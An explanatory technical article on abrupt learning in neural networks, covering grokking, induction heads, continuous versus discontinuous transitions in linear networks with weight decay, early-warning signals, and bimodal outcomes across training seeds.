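# Discontinuous and continuous transitions in neural network training: how to tell them apart and whether they can be predicted

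## Background: training runs, seeds and sudden changes

Neural networks mostly improve gradually as they train, but sometimes a network gains an ability within a short stretch of training, after a long period in which its measured performance barely changed. Many researchers call this a phase transition, a term from physics, where it is used for boiling water and magnets. In physics the term has a precise meaning, and different kinds of transition behave differently. Researchers don't yet know how much of this applies to neural networks, and the answer affects whether abrupt changes could be predicted.

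### A training run

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A *training run* is one complete optimisation of those weights from a set of starting values. At each step, the training program feeds the network some examples and computes the *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next.

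Computing the loss over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so the program usually takes a small random sample, a minibatch. This is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). If $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $L$ for the loss over all the training data and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(w_t) + \xi_t\big),$$

where $\xi_t$ is the error that comes from using a sample. It averages out to zero and shrinks as the minibatch grows. This *SGD noise* keeps jostling the weights even where the loss is almost flat, and it can carry a network out of one solution and into another. Many experiments use Adam, a variant that rescales the step for each weight separately, and add *weight decay*, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, the general name for pressure towards simpler solutions.

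A *seed* is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different weights, and sometimes with different abilities.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Once a run is over, checkpoints are most of what researchers can study, so their spacing limits what researchers can learn. Pythia, a family of open language models built for studying training, has checkpoints at the start, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. But checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can't show whether an ability that appears between steps 20,000 and 21,000 took nine steps to form or 900.

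To find out whether a network has learned a rule or only memorized its training examples, researchers keep some examples out of training and measure the share of them that the network gets right. This is *held-out accuracy*, also called test or validation accuracy. It is a coarse measure because it counts only whether the network's most probable answer is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy may still be zero, if a wrong answer is still slightly more probable each time. Once the correct answers become the most probable, accuracy jumps, even though nothing inside the network changed suddenly.

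### Grokking

In grokking, a network starts to generalise only long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the first full account of it in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of arithmetic operations. One was division modulo 97, in which x/y means the number from 0 to 96 that gives x when multiplied by y, after discarding multiples of 97. The network received half of the equations, with every number written as an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the rest. It was nearly perfect on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did hardly better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that the team discovered this by accident, after leaving a small network training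 far past the point at which people normally stop.

The division example is extreme. Power and colleagues left out weight decay there to show how late generalisation can begin. They used it in most of their other experiments and found that it more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other measures they tried. Plots of grokking also tend to have a logarithmic time axis, on which a rise between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 looks abrupt even though it could take up most of the run.

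The delay also depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues typically saw it when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the steps allowed. With more data, the training and held-out curves rose closer together. The delay is not limited to arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. In their account, grokking occurs because training loss and held-out loss depend differently on the size of the weights, so a network's weights can be at a size where training loss is low but held-out loss is still high.

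### Induction heads

The other standard example comes from language models. A transformer contains many *attention heads*. At each position in a text, an attention head gives weights to earlier positions and brings information forward from them. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the head raises the probability that B comes next.

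The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which attaches to each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head then looks for a position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. This works for any A and B, including random strings that never occurred in training, but it can also make predictions worse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Once the heads had formed, the model became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

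In that work, published in March 2022, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured *in-context learning*, a model's use of the text it has already read, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats (units of loss on a natural-logarithm scale). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. This means that the probability a model gave to the correct token was typically at most 16% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th before the rise, and about 50% higher after it. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which averages over everything the model does, showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this a "phase change", "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting".

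Models with a single layer showed none of this, as expected if the ability needs two heads in sequence. When the team altered the architecture so that one head could read the previous token directly, in-context learning also appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in deeper ones. Removing induction heads from small trained models took away most of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational and came from 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, compared with 200 for the small ones. Later work has partly filled that gap. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion kept some of its ability. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.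 *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length.

### Order parameters and control parameters

Physicists describe a transition using a *control parameter*, which the experimenter sets, and an *order parameter*, a measured quantity that takes clearly different values before and after the transition. For water at ordinary pressure, temperature can serve as the control parameter and density as the order parameter. At 100 °C the density drops more than a thousandfold as the liquid turns to steam. When an iron magnet is heated, its magnetisation falls more and more steeply but reaches zero, at about 770 °C, without any jump. Roughly speaking, boiling is a discontinuous transition and the loss of magnetism is a continuous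 one.

For a neural network, the control parameter might be the fraction of the data used for training, the strength of weight decay or the size of the model. The order parameter needs more careful choice because held-out accuracy, the obvious candidate, can jump for the trivial reason given above. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends a statistic other than the one whose jump needs explaining, ideally one tied to the mechanism inside the network. For example, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a network's internal activity on held-out examples concentrates in a few directions.

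### Change during a run and change between runs

Discussions of abrupt learning often confuse two questions. The first is whether a quantity changes suddenly over the steps of a single training run. The second is whether the *final* result changes suddenly as the amount of data, regularisation or network size is varied across many runs. The original reports of grokking and the induction-head bump concern the first question, while the physicist's definition of a transition concerns the second.

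Water shows that a jump in a property at a particular temperature is different from a rapid change over time. Its density jumps at 100 °C, yet a pot held at that temperature takes many minutes to boil away. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point and then freeze in a moment, even though the thermostat setting hasn't changed.

The original grokking experiments contain a similar case. Power and colleagues trained networks on the multiplication table of the rearrangements of five objects. Over a range of data fractions, every setting led to the same final accuracy, 100%, but networks took longer to generalise when they had less data. Where the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, each further 1% removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, so five such cuts multiply it by between five and eight. Within that range, held-out accuracy can rise late and abruptly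 in each run even though final accuracy does not depend on the control parameter, the data fraction. If the experimenter stops every run at 100,000 steps, the slowest networks count as failures, and a plot of accuracy against data fraction shows a threshold that partly reflects the step limit.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, distinguish two kinds of transition. They study a network that represents several input features in a smaller number of internal dimensions. During SGD training, its loss plateaus and then drops, sometimes more than once. They call these drops dynamical transitions and describe their formal status as "elusive". They also study the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given a certain number of training examples. As that number grows, most of the probability can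 move from one region of weights to another, and this kind of transition has an exact mathematical definition. Chen and colleagues propose that a posterior transition underlies each dynamical one, but testing this hypothesis requires distinguishing the two.

Much of the literature uses "phase transition" for almost any steep curve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that the term comes from physics, and that training time, learning rate or model scale takes the place of temperature. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses the training step as the control parameter, and calls a jump in the internal states of one Pythia model between steps 256 and 512 a phase transition. The jump is real, but the training step is an odd control parameter because, unlike temperature, it can't be held fixed while the system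 settles. Pythia also has no checkpoint between those two steps, so we can't tell how steep the change was.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that measured quantities in a finite system normally vary smoothly with the control parameter, and that a transition in the strict sense exists only in the limit of an ever larger system. Bi and colleagues therefore do not accept a steep training curve at one system size as sufficient evidence of a transition. They train networks with 50 seeds at each combination of table size and data fraction and compare the networks' final states.

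### Why the kind of transition matters

The distinction matters partly because it affects whether a transition can be detected in advance. As a system nears a continuous transition, its current state becomes less stable and it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. An observer could in principle measure this slowing before the transition. A system that jumps out of a state that is still stable may not show this sign.

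The kind of transition also determines what researchers can learn from intermediate cases. Suppose a laboratory tests increasingly large models for a dangerous skill. If the skill grows steeply but smoothly with size, a mid-sized model will have some of it, and the tests may detect it. If the skill jumps at a critical size, no model will have only part of it, and failing to find it just below that size is weak evidence that the next larger model lacks it. Olsson and colleagues raise the same concern about training time, since unwanted behaviour could form abruptly between checkpoints.

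The timing of a sudden change can vary widely between seeds, so one run may not be representative. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. They recorded the step at which each model first continued a repeated string of numbers correctly. In the run they plot, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, just as attention heads with previous-token and copying patterns appeared. That step differed widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never acquired the ability, while all ten seeds did at 160 and at 410 million weights, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. They used a single prompt because arrival times shift a little from prompt to prompt,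 but they confirmed the pattern with several.

Changes with model size can mislead in the same way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on addition tended to end up either good or bad at handling longer numbers, depending on the seed. As model size increases, the ability seems to appear suddenly with one seed but improves smoothly with another. *PolyPythias*, by contrast, found that language-model training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The two findings are probably compatible, because overall performance averages over many abilities and can be steady even if the time at which each ability appears depends on the seed.

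## What makes a transition discontinuous, continuous or neither

Boiling water and a heated magnet roughly illustrate discontinuous and continuous transitions. Classifying a neural network's transition as one, the other or neither requires definitions that apply to weights and losses. Physics has two. One uses the free energy, a quantity that a system minimises when it settles, and classifies a transition by how smoothly the minimum value changes with the control parameter. The other classifies it by how each state in which the system can rest stops being stable. The two definitions usually give the same kind of transition but can place it at different points, which explains much of the confusion over whether an abrupt change gives any warning.

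### A network with one weight

In a *linear network*, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has. Its training is still nonlinear because the loss depends on the product of these matrices.

Suppose the data contain one feature, a direction in the input that predicts a direction in the output, and call the strength of this link $s$. If each of $L$ layers carries the feature with the same weight $w$, the network's overall response to it is the *learned product* $w^L$, which should ideally equal $s$. With weight decay of strength $\beta$, the loss is

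$$V(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w^L - s)^2 + \tfrac{L\beta}{2}\,w^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty for having $L$ weights of size $w$. The control parameter is $\beta$. The order parameter is the learned product, which is zero if the network has not learned the feature.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that a full linear network splits into separate problems of this form, one per feature. The main condition is that the directions along which the inputs vary are also the ones that predict the outputs. The paper's loss is twice $V$, which doesn't change where the transitions occur. Assuming equal weights in all layers is natural, because weight decay makes any imbalance between neighbouring layers shrink exponentially.

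Training with tiny steps and no noise moves the weight downhill:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{V'(w)}{L}.$$

The slope is divided by $L$ because each layer has its own weight, which responds only to its share of the slope. The weight comes to rest where the slope is zero. A resting point is stable if the loss curves upwards there, so that the weight returns after a small displacement. The displacement shrinks at a rate $V''/L$, so the weight returns more slowly where the loss curves less.

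### Two layers: a continuous transition

With two layers, the slope is $V'(w) = 2w\,(w^2 - s + \beta)$. The unlearned state, $w = 0$, is always a resting point, and the curvature there is $2(\beta - s)$. When $\beta$ is larger than $s$, the curvature is positive and the unlearned state is the only resting point. When $\beta$ is smaller than $s$, the unlearned state is unstable and there are two new stable states at $w = \pm\sqrt{s-\beta}$, both with the learned product $s - \beta$.

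As an experimenter lowers $\beta$, the product therefore stays at zero until $\beta = s$ and then starts to grow, reaching only 0.01 at $\beta = s - 0.01$. In a *continuous transition* like this one, the order parameter changes without a jump, but its rate of change is singular. Here the product's growth per unit decrease in $\beta$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $\beta = s$.

The curvature falls to zero at the transition, so the closer the network is to the transition, the more slowly it recovers from a disturbance. Suppose a disturbance moves the weight from 0 to 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.5 above $s$, the weight falls back to 0.01 in about 4.6 units of time. At $\beta = s$ this takes 4,950 units, because the decay is no longer exponential. Ladewig and colleagues derive that the decay is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ at long times, and identify it as the critical slowing down known from physics.

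The free energy leads to the same classification. In physics it is the energy minus temperature times entropy, where entropy measures how many arrangements a state has. Training without noise has zero temperature, so the free energy $F(\beta)$ is the smallest value of $V$ at a given $\beta$. It equals $s^2/2$ above the transition and $s\beta - \beta^2/2$ below it. The slopes of these two curves, 0 and $s - \beta$, are equal at $\beta = s$, but their second derivatives, 0 and $-1$, are not. Physicists follow Paul Ehrenfest in naming a transition after the lowest-order derivative of the free energy that jumps, so this one is second-order.

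For any number of layers, the slope of the free energy $F$ with respect to $\beta$ is $Lw^2/2$, evaluated at the best weight. (The best weight also shifts with $\beta$, but a small shift from a minimum leaves the loss unchanged to first order.) A kink in $F$ therefore means the best weight jumps.

### Three layers: a discontinuous transition

With a third layer, the slope becomes $V'(w) = 3w\,(w^4 - sw + \beta)$. The curvature at $w = 0$ is $3\beta$, so the unlearned state stays stable for any positive $\beta$, however useful the feature. A small weight lowers the error by about $sw^3$ but adds $\tfrac{3}{2}\beta w^2$ to the penalty, and for small enough $w$ the added penalty is always larger. All three layers need sizeable weights before the feature lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty.

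The other resting points satisfy $\beta = w(s - w^3)$. As $w$ increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a maximum and falls back to zero. For any $\beta$ below the maximum there are thus two solutions. The larger is a stable learned state, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between the learned and unlearned states. The maximum lies at $w^3 = s/4$, which gives

$$\beta_{\text{fold}} = 3\left(\frac{s}{4}\right)^{4/3} \approx 0.351 \quad \text{for } s = 0.8.$$

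At this value the stable state and the barrier top meet, and above it neither exists. This is a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation. If $\beta$ rises slowly in a network that has learned the feature, the learned product shrinks to 0.2 and then collapses to 0.

Below the fold the network has two stable states, and one of them usually has a lower loss than the other. Setting $V(w) = V(0)$ shows that they are equally good when the product is $s/2$, at

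$$\beta_{\text{equal}} = \left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^{4/3} \approx 0.295 .$$

The learned state is better at smaller $\beta$, and the unlearned state is better at larger $\beta$. At this point the *best* product jumps between 0 and 0.4, and the slope of the free energy between 0 and 0.81. This is a *discontinuous transition*, called first-order in Ehrenfest's scheme.

According to the free energy, the transition is at $\beta = 0.295$, but a network trained without noise does not change state there. A network that has already learned the feature keeps it up to $\beta = 0.351$, while one that starts with very small weights won't learn it at any positive $\beta$. Between 0.295 and 0.351 the learned state is *metastable*, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances although a better state exists. Below 0.295 the unlearned state is metastable instead. The network needs enough noise to cross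 the barrier out of a metastable state. At $\beta = 0.295$ the barrier is 0.022 high, compared with a loss of 0.32 in either state.

It is easy to mistake a stable state for the global minimum. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same fold and run trapping experiments at $\beta = 0.32$, described below in the section on hysteresis. They call the fully learned state the global minimum at this $\beta$. But their weaker feature has strength 0.8, and the formula gives a loss of 0.340 with that feature learned and 0.320 without it, so the fully learned state is stable but isn't the global minimum.

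Physicists who simulate magnets face a similar problem. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) describes classifiers trained on simulations of a simple magnet. The team could use an exact critical temperature for the continuous transition. There was no exact critical field for reversals of the magnetisation driven by a magnetic field, because the original state survives for a while as a metastable one, so the team dated each reversal to when the magnetisation was changing fastest.

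### How depth decides the kind

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved the general pattern for linear networks with weight decay, including networks with random noise in their neurons:

- With no hidden layer (plain linear regression) there is no transition.
- With one hidden layer, which corresponds to $L = 2$ above, there is a second-order transition at the point where $\beta$ equals the strength of the link between input and output.
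- With two or more hidden layers, the transition is first-order.
- In the limit of infinite depth, the free energy itself jumps at $\beta = 0$, which they call a zeroth-order transition.

They also proved that at finite depth, even for nonlinear networks, the lowest achievable training loss never jumps as $\beta$ varies. A slight increase in $\beta$ raises the loss of any fixed set of weights only slightly, so the minimum over all sets can't jump either. If the final training loss jumps when an experimenter varies weight decay, some of the runs must have failed to reach the minimum, for instance because they got stuck in a metastable state.

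In their experiments, a linear network with one hidden layer transitioned at about $\beta = 0.45$, close to the predicted value, and one with two hidden layers transitioned at about 0.15. Networks with the smooth tanh nonlinearity showed the same two kinds of transition at the same depths. This makes sense because tanh is almost linear for small inputs, and the kind of transition depends on behavior near zero weights. The argument doesn't apply to ReLU, a very common nonlinearity, because ReLU has a kink at zero. So the classification is exact for linear networks and plausible for some others, but the number of layers in a modern language model isn't enough to determine which kind of transition it will have.

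Ziyin and Ueda had no formula for the position of the first-order transition. Ladewig and colleagues supply one for any depth, along with the position of the fold. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{fold}}}{\beta_{\text{equal}}} = \frac{L}{2^{\,2-2/L}} .$$

The ratio is 1 for two layers, where the two points coincide, 1.19 for three and 2.9 for ten. A ten-layer network can therefore retain a feature at almost three times the regularisation at which losing it would start to lower the loss.

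Real data contain many features, each with its own transition. As $\beta$ falls, the network can learn them in order of strength. Ladewig and colleagues give the example of features with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. With two layers, the transitions lie at exactly those values of $\beta$. With three layers, the equal-loss points are about 0.371, 0.179 and 0.080. With thousands of features of slightly different strengths, the total loss would look almost smooth even if the network learned each one in a jump. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence against discontinuous transitions in individual abilities.

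### Why a true singularity needs an infinite system

So far there has been no noise. A physical system at temperature $T$ doesn't sit at the bottom of a valley. It visits each state with a probability proportional to $e^{-V/T}$, and researchers often model SGD noise roughly this way, with an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. The free energy is then

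$$F(\beta) = -T \log \int e^{-V(w)/T}\,dw .$$

For this loss, the integral is positive and changes smoothly with $\beta$, so its logarithm is also smooth. At any temperature above zero, a system with a finite number of weights therefore has no kink in its free energy and no jump in its average product, which changes steeply but smoothly at the transition.

A system with only two states shows how the step sharpens. Let $\Delta$ be the loss of the learned state minus that of the unlearned state, and ignore any difference in the widths of the valleys. The probability of finding the system in the learned state is

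$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/T}} ,$$

which falls from 90% to 10% as $\Delta$ rises by $4.4\,T$. In the three-layer example with $T = 0.01$, this takes a change in $\beta$ of about 0.05. Now suppose that $N$ such units have to switch together. The difference in loss is $N$ times as large, so the step is $N$ times as narrow. For a million units, it spans about 0.00000005. Only an infinite number of units makes it a true jump.

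Ziyin and Ueda instead keep the number of weights fixed and let the temperature go to zero, which turns the integral back into the smallest value of $V$. Their transitions are therefore exact at any network size, but only for the weights that minimize $V$. In a network that explores its states under steady noise, the same transitions are smoothed out.

If the $N$ units instead switch *independently*, the average share of learned units follows the same curve for a million units as for one. A larger system only makes the measurement less noisy. This is a *crossover*, a steep change that stays smooth however large the system is. A crossover and a rounded transition can look identical at a single system size, so an experimenter has to repeat the measurement at several sizes and see whether the step narrows. Bi and colleagues varied the size of their arithmetic tables for this reason.

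### An abrupt curve with no transition

A training curve can also be abrupt when no control parameter changes and no stable state disappears. Take the two-layer network again, switch off weight decay, and write $u$ for the learned product $w^2$. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}} ,$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this solution and compared it with simulations. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed it reasonably well, and so did networks with tanh, though the authors expected the match for tanh to depend on the task.

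With $s = 1$ and a start of $10^{-6}$, the network has learned half of the feature at $t \approx 6.9$. The loss stays within 1% of its initial value until $t \approx 4.3$, while the rise from 10% to 90% of the feature takes only 2.2 time units. The same equation holds throughout and $u$ grows from the first step, even though the loss plot shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, much like the curves that people call phase transitions. The unlearned state is unstable from the start, with curvature $2(\beta - s) = -2$, and the network leaves it slowly because it starts so close to it.

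A smaller initial value lengthens the plateau but doesn't speed up the rise. Starting from $10^{-12}$, the network learns half of the feature by $t \approx 13.8$, and the rise still lasts 2.2. This curve looks steeper than the earlier one when the plot is scaled to fit the whole run. In the limit of an infinitely small initial value, it would look like a perfect step, although the rise would take just as long.

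The plateau does allow a kind of warning, because $u$ reaches a thousandth of its final value about halfway through the wait, at $t \approx 3.45$. While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate $r = 2s$. Growing from a millionth to a thousandth of the final value is a 1,000-fold increase, which takes a time of $\ln(1000)/r$. Growing from a thousandth to roughly the final value is another 1,000-fold increase and takes about as long. A stronger feature shortens both halves equally, so $u$ reaches a thousandth of its final value about halfway through the wait whatever the growth rate.

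Someone who can measure $u$ to one part in a thousand therefore notices the change halfway through the plateau, when the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. But it is hard to know what to measure, because $u$ is the response to one particular feature, and nobody may have thought of that feature yet.

The halfway rule depends on exponential growth, which a three-layer network without weight decay doesn't have. The product of its weights, $u$, follows $du/dt = 3u^{4/3}(s-u)$. From the same start and with $s = 1$, it reaches a thousandth at $t \approx 90$ and a half at $t \approx 99$, completing most of its rise in about 2 units of time. The visible part of the approach lasts longer than with two layers, but it takes up only the last tenth of the wait.

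*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives how strongly SGD noise makes the learned product fluctuate during training, and shows that this noise peaks before the network has fully learned the feature. For two layers and error-free labels, the formula puts the peak where the product reaches exactly half its final value, in the middle of the rise. Early on, the noise is about proportional to $u$, so it is as hard to see as the growing feature and doesn't reveal the change any sooner.

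Plateaus like this are common outside machine learning. They occur near *saddles*, states that are stable in some directions and unstable in others. A system moves so slowly near a saddle that an observer may take it for stable. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, argue that systems with many variables often change abruptly by escaping from a saddle. They developed a warning signal for this mechanism, which earlier work on such signals had missed.

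### What could be seen beforehand

Many people believe that continuous transitions can be predicted but discontinuous ones can't. They usually argue that a discontinuous transition happens when two valleys become equally deep, and neither has to be flat at that moment. The three-layer example supports this argument for a network that switches at $\beta = 0.295$. The curvature there is 0.88 in the unlearned state and 1.77 in the learned one, so the network would show no unusual slowing before it switched.

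But a network without noise doesn't switch there. It stays in the learned state until the fold, and its valley flattens on the way. The time a small disturbance takes to shrink to about a third of its size rises from 1.7 at $\beta = 0.295$ to 4.7 at $\beta = 0.34$ and 19 at $\beta = 0.35$, just before the collapse. *Tipping Cascades in a Multi-patch System with Noise and Spatial Coupling* describes this slowing as a generic property of local bifurcations, which include the fold. For neural networks, Hennick and Corlouer prove in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that one of their training signals gives early warning of second-order transitions. Their result doesn't imply that a fold would give no warning.

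The unlearned state gives much less warning. It meets no fold at any positive $\beta$, and its recovery time is $1/\beta$. This lengthens gradually as the regularisation weakens, from 3.4 at $\beta = 0.295$ to 10 at $\beta = 0.1$, with no distinct change at the point where learning becomes worthwhile. In this model, slowing can therefore be used to predict the abrupt loss of a feature but not its abrupt gain. This is a problem for predicting new abilities, although a model with a single weight is weak evidence about large networks.

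When noise pushes a system out of a stable state, there may be no warning. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, includes simulations of a system with two alternative states, held far from either fold. Strong, steady noise made it switch between them without consistent warning, although weak signals were sometimes possible. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes such noise-driven changes from those in which a state loses its stability. It also describes a third mechanism, in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with a state that still exists. A sudden change in weight decay or learning rate might cause this third kind of transition in a neural network.

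Even a fold can occur without a visible warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes simple ecological models in which the most common warning signals do not appear before a collapse. The slowing occurs along one direction in the space of possible states, and a measurement that barely responds to movement in that direction misses it. A network with millions of weights has a great many directions in which the slowing could occur, so a given measurement may miss it.

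The table lists the main cases, assuming that the experimenter holds the settings fixed or changes them slowly.

| Case | Example | What jumps | What could be seen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous loss of stability | Two layers, $\beta$ lowered through $s$ | Only the rate at which the product changes with $\beta$ | Ever slower recovery from small disturbances |
| Jump at a fold | Three layers, feature learned, $\beta$ raised through 0.351 | The product, from 0.2 to 0 | Slower recovery, if the measurement responds to the direction that is slowing |
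| Noise-driven jump before the fold | Three layers with SGD noise, $\beta$ between 0 and 0.351 | The product, between 0 and its learned value (0.4 at $\beta = 0.295$) | Often nothing; the noise level and barrier height give an average waiting time but not the moment |
| Slow departure from an unstable plateau | Two layers, no weight decay, tiny starting weights | Nothing; the curve is steep but smooth in time | Early growth of the right quantity, while the loss is still almost flat |
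| Crossover | Many noisy units that switch independently | Nothing, at any system size | Partial change at intermediate settings |

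## Two clusters of outcomes across random seeds

The network in the three-layer example has two stable states whenever the regularisation strength $\beta$ is between 0 and 0.351. Suppose it is trained 200 times at $\beta = 0.295$, with a new seed each time. Runs that start with small weights mostly end with a learned product near 0, and runs that start with large weights mostly end near 0.4. Few end in between, because the slope of the loss pushes the weight towards one of the two stable states. A histogram of the 200 results is therefore *bimodal*, meaning that it has two peaks.

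As $\beta$ increases, the upper peak moves down only to 0.2 and then vanishes at the fold. With two layers, the histogram has a single peak that moves continuously to zero. Two clusters across seeds are therefore a natural sign of a discontinuous transition.

SGD noise partly fills the gap between the clusters. At an effective temperature of 0.01, weights at the top of the 0.022 barrier are $e^{-2.2} \approx 0.11$ times as common as weights at the bottom of either valley. If ten such units had to switch together, the factor would be $e^{-22}$ and the gap would be practically empty.

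### Testing for two peaks

A histogram is the obvious first check, but its shape depends on the width of the bins, and a handful of runs will often show a gap by chance. The usual formal test is Hartigan's dip test. Let $F(x)$ be the share of runs with a result of at most $x$. If the results have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The *dip*, which *Sparse clusterability* defines formally, is the distance from $F$ to the closest curve $G$ of that shape:

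$$D = \min_{G}\;\max_x\;|F(x) - G(x)| .$$

The dip statistic is close to zero for a large sample with one peak. Its maximum is 0.25, which it reaches when half the runs give one exact value and the other half give another.

To turn a dip into a p-value, a statistician compares it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* describes how the standard table was computed from about a million such samples for each size. Comparing against the flat distribution makes the test strict because, by a plausible conjecture, no other single-peaked distribution looks more bimodal in large samples. In simulations reported in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, the test reliably separated two equal bell curves only when their centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart, even with 31,000 points. Two such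 curves form a single hump until their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so the two-peaked cases the test missed had only shallow valleys.

The other common method fits the data with one bell curve and then with a mixture of two, and compares the fits by the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L},$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ the number of runs and $\hat{L}$ the likelihood of the best fit. Lower is better, and the first term penalises the extra parameters. But this answers a slightly different question. Two overlapping curves can describe a lopsided single peak better than one curve does, so a win for the mixture doesn't prove that there are two peaks.

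The two methods can disagree. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), four of ten runs of the same training recipe scored around 0.09 and the other six around 0.80. BIC favored the mixture by 13 points, a large margin, although the mixture fits five parameters to ten numbers. The dip test gave p = 0.07, which the paper counts as rejecting a single peak, although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Good things peak in pairs* compares the dip test with the bimodality coefficient and concludes that neither is fully reliable alone. It recommends using both and looking at the distribution itself if they disagree.

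### Gradual shifts behind sudden jumps

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks and tested them on longer sequences than any in training. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. They trained it on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested it on 60, using 250 seeds per model size. In the addition task, they trained on up to 35 digits and tested on 40, using 200 seeds per model size. They varied the number of layers and attention heads separately.

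At many sizes, the runs on both tasks fell into a successful cluster and a failing one. As the addition networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high at a certain size. The mean accuracy, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those runs all rose more smoothly. A small rise in the success rate between one size and the next, say from 45% to 55%, is enough to change the most common result from failure to success. Someone who trains one network per size will probably see a sudden jump in accuracy, and someone else using different seeds may see it at a different size.

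One change was also abrupt in the whole distribution. Addition networks with one or two layers formed a single cluster of failures. With three layers, a second cluster, of successes, appeared already well separated from the first. The same happened when the number of attention heads per layer increased from one to two. Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, single-layer networks of every width failed on long sequences, although they were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on. The minimum capacity was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single run per size would tend to overestimate it.

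On counting, mean accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve as a four-layer network was made wider. The accuracy of successful runs kept rising with width, and the mean dipped only because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

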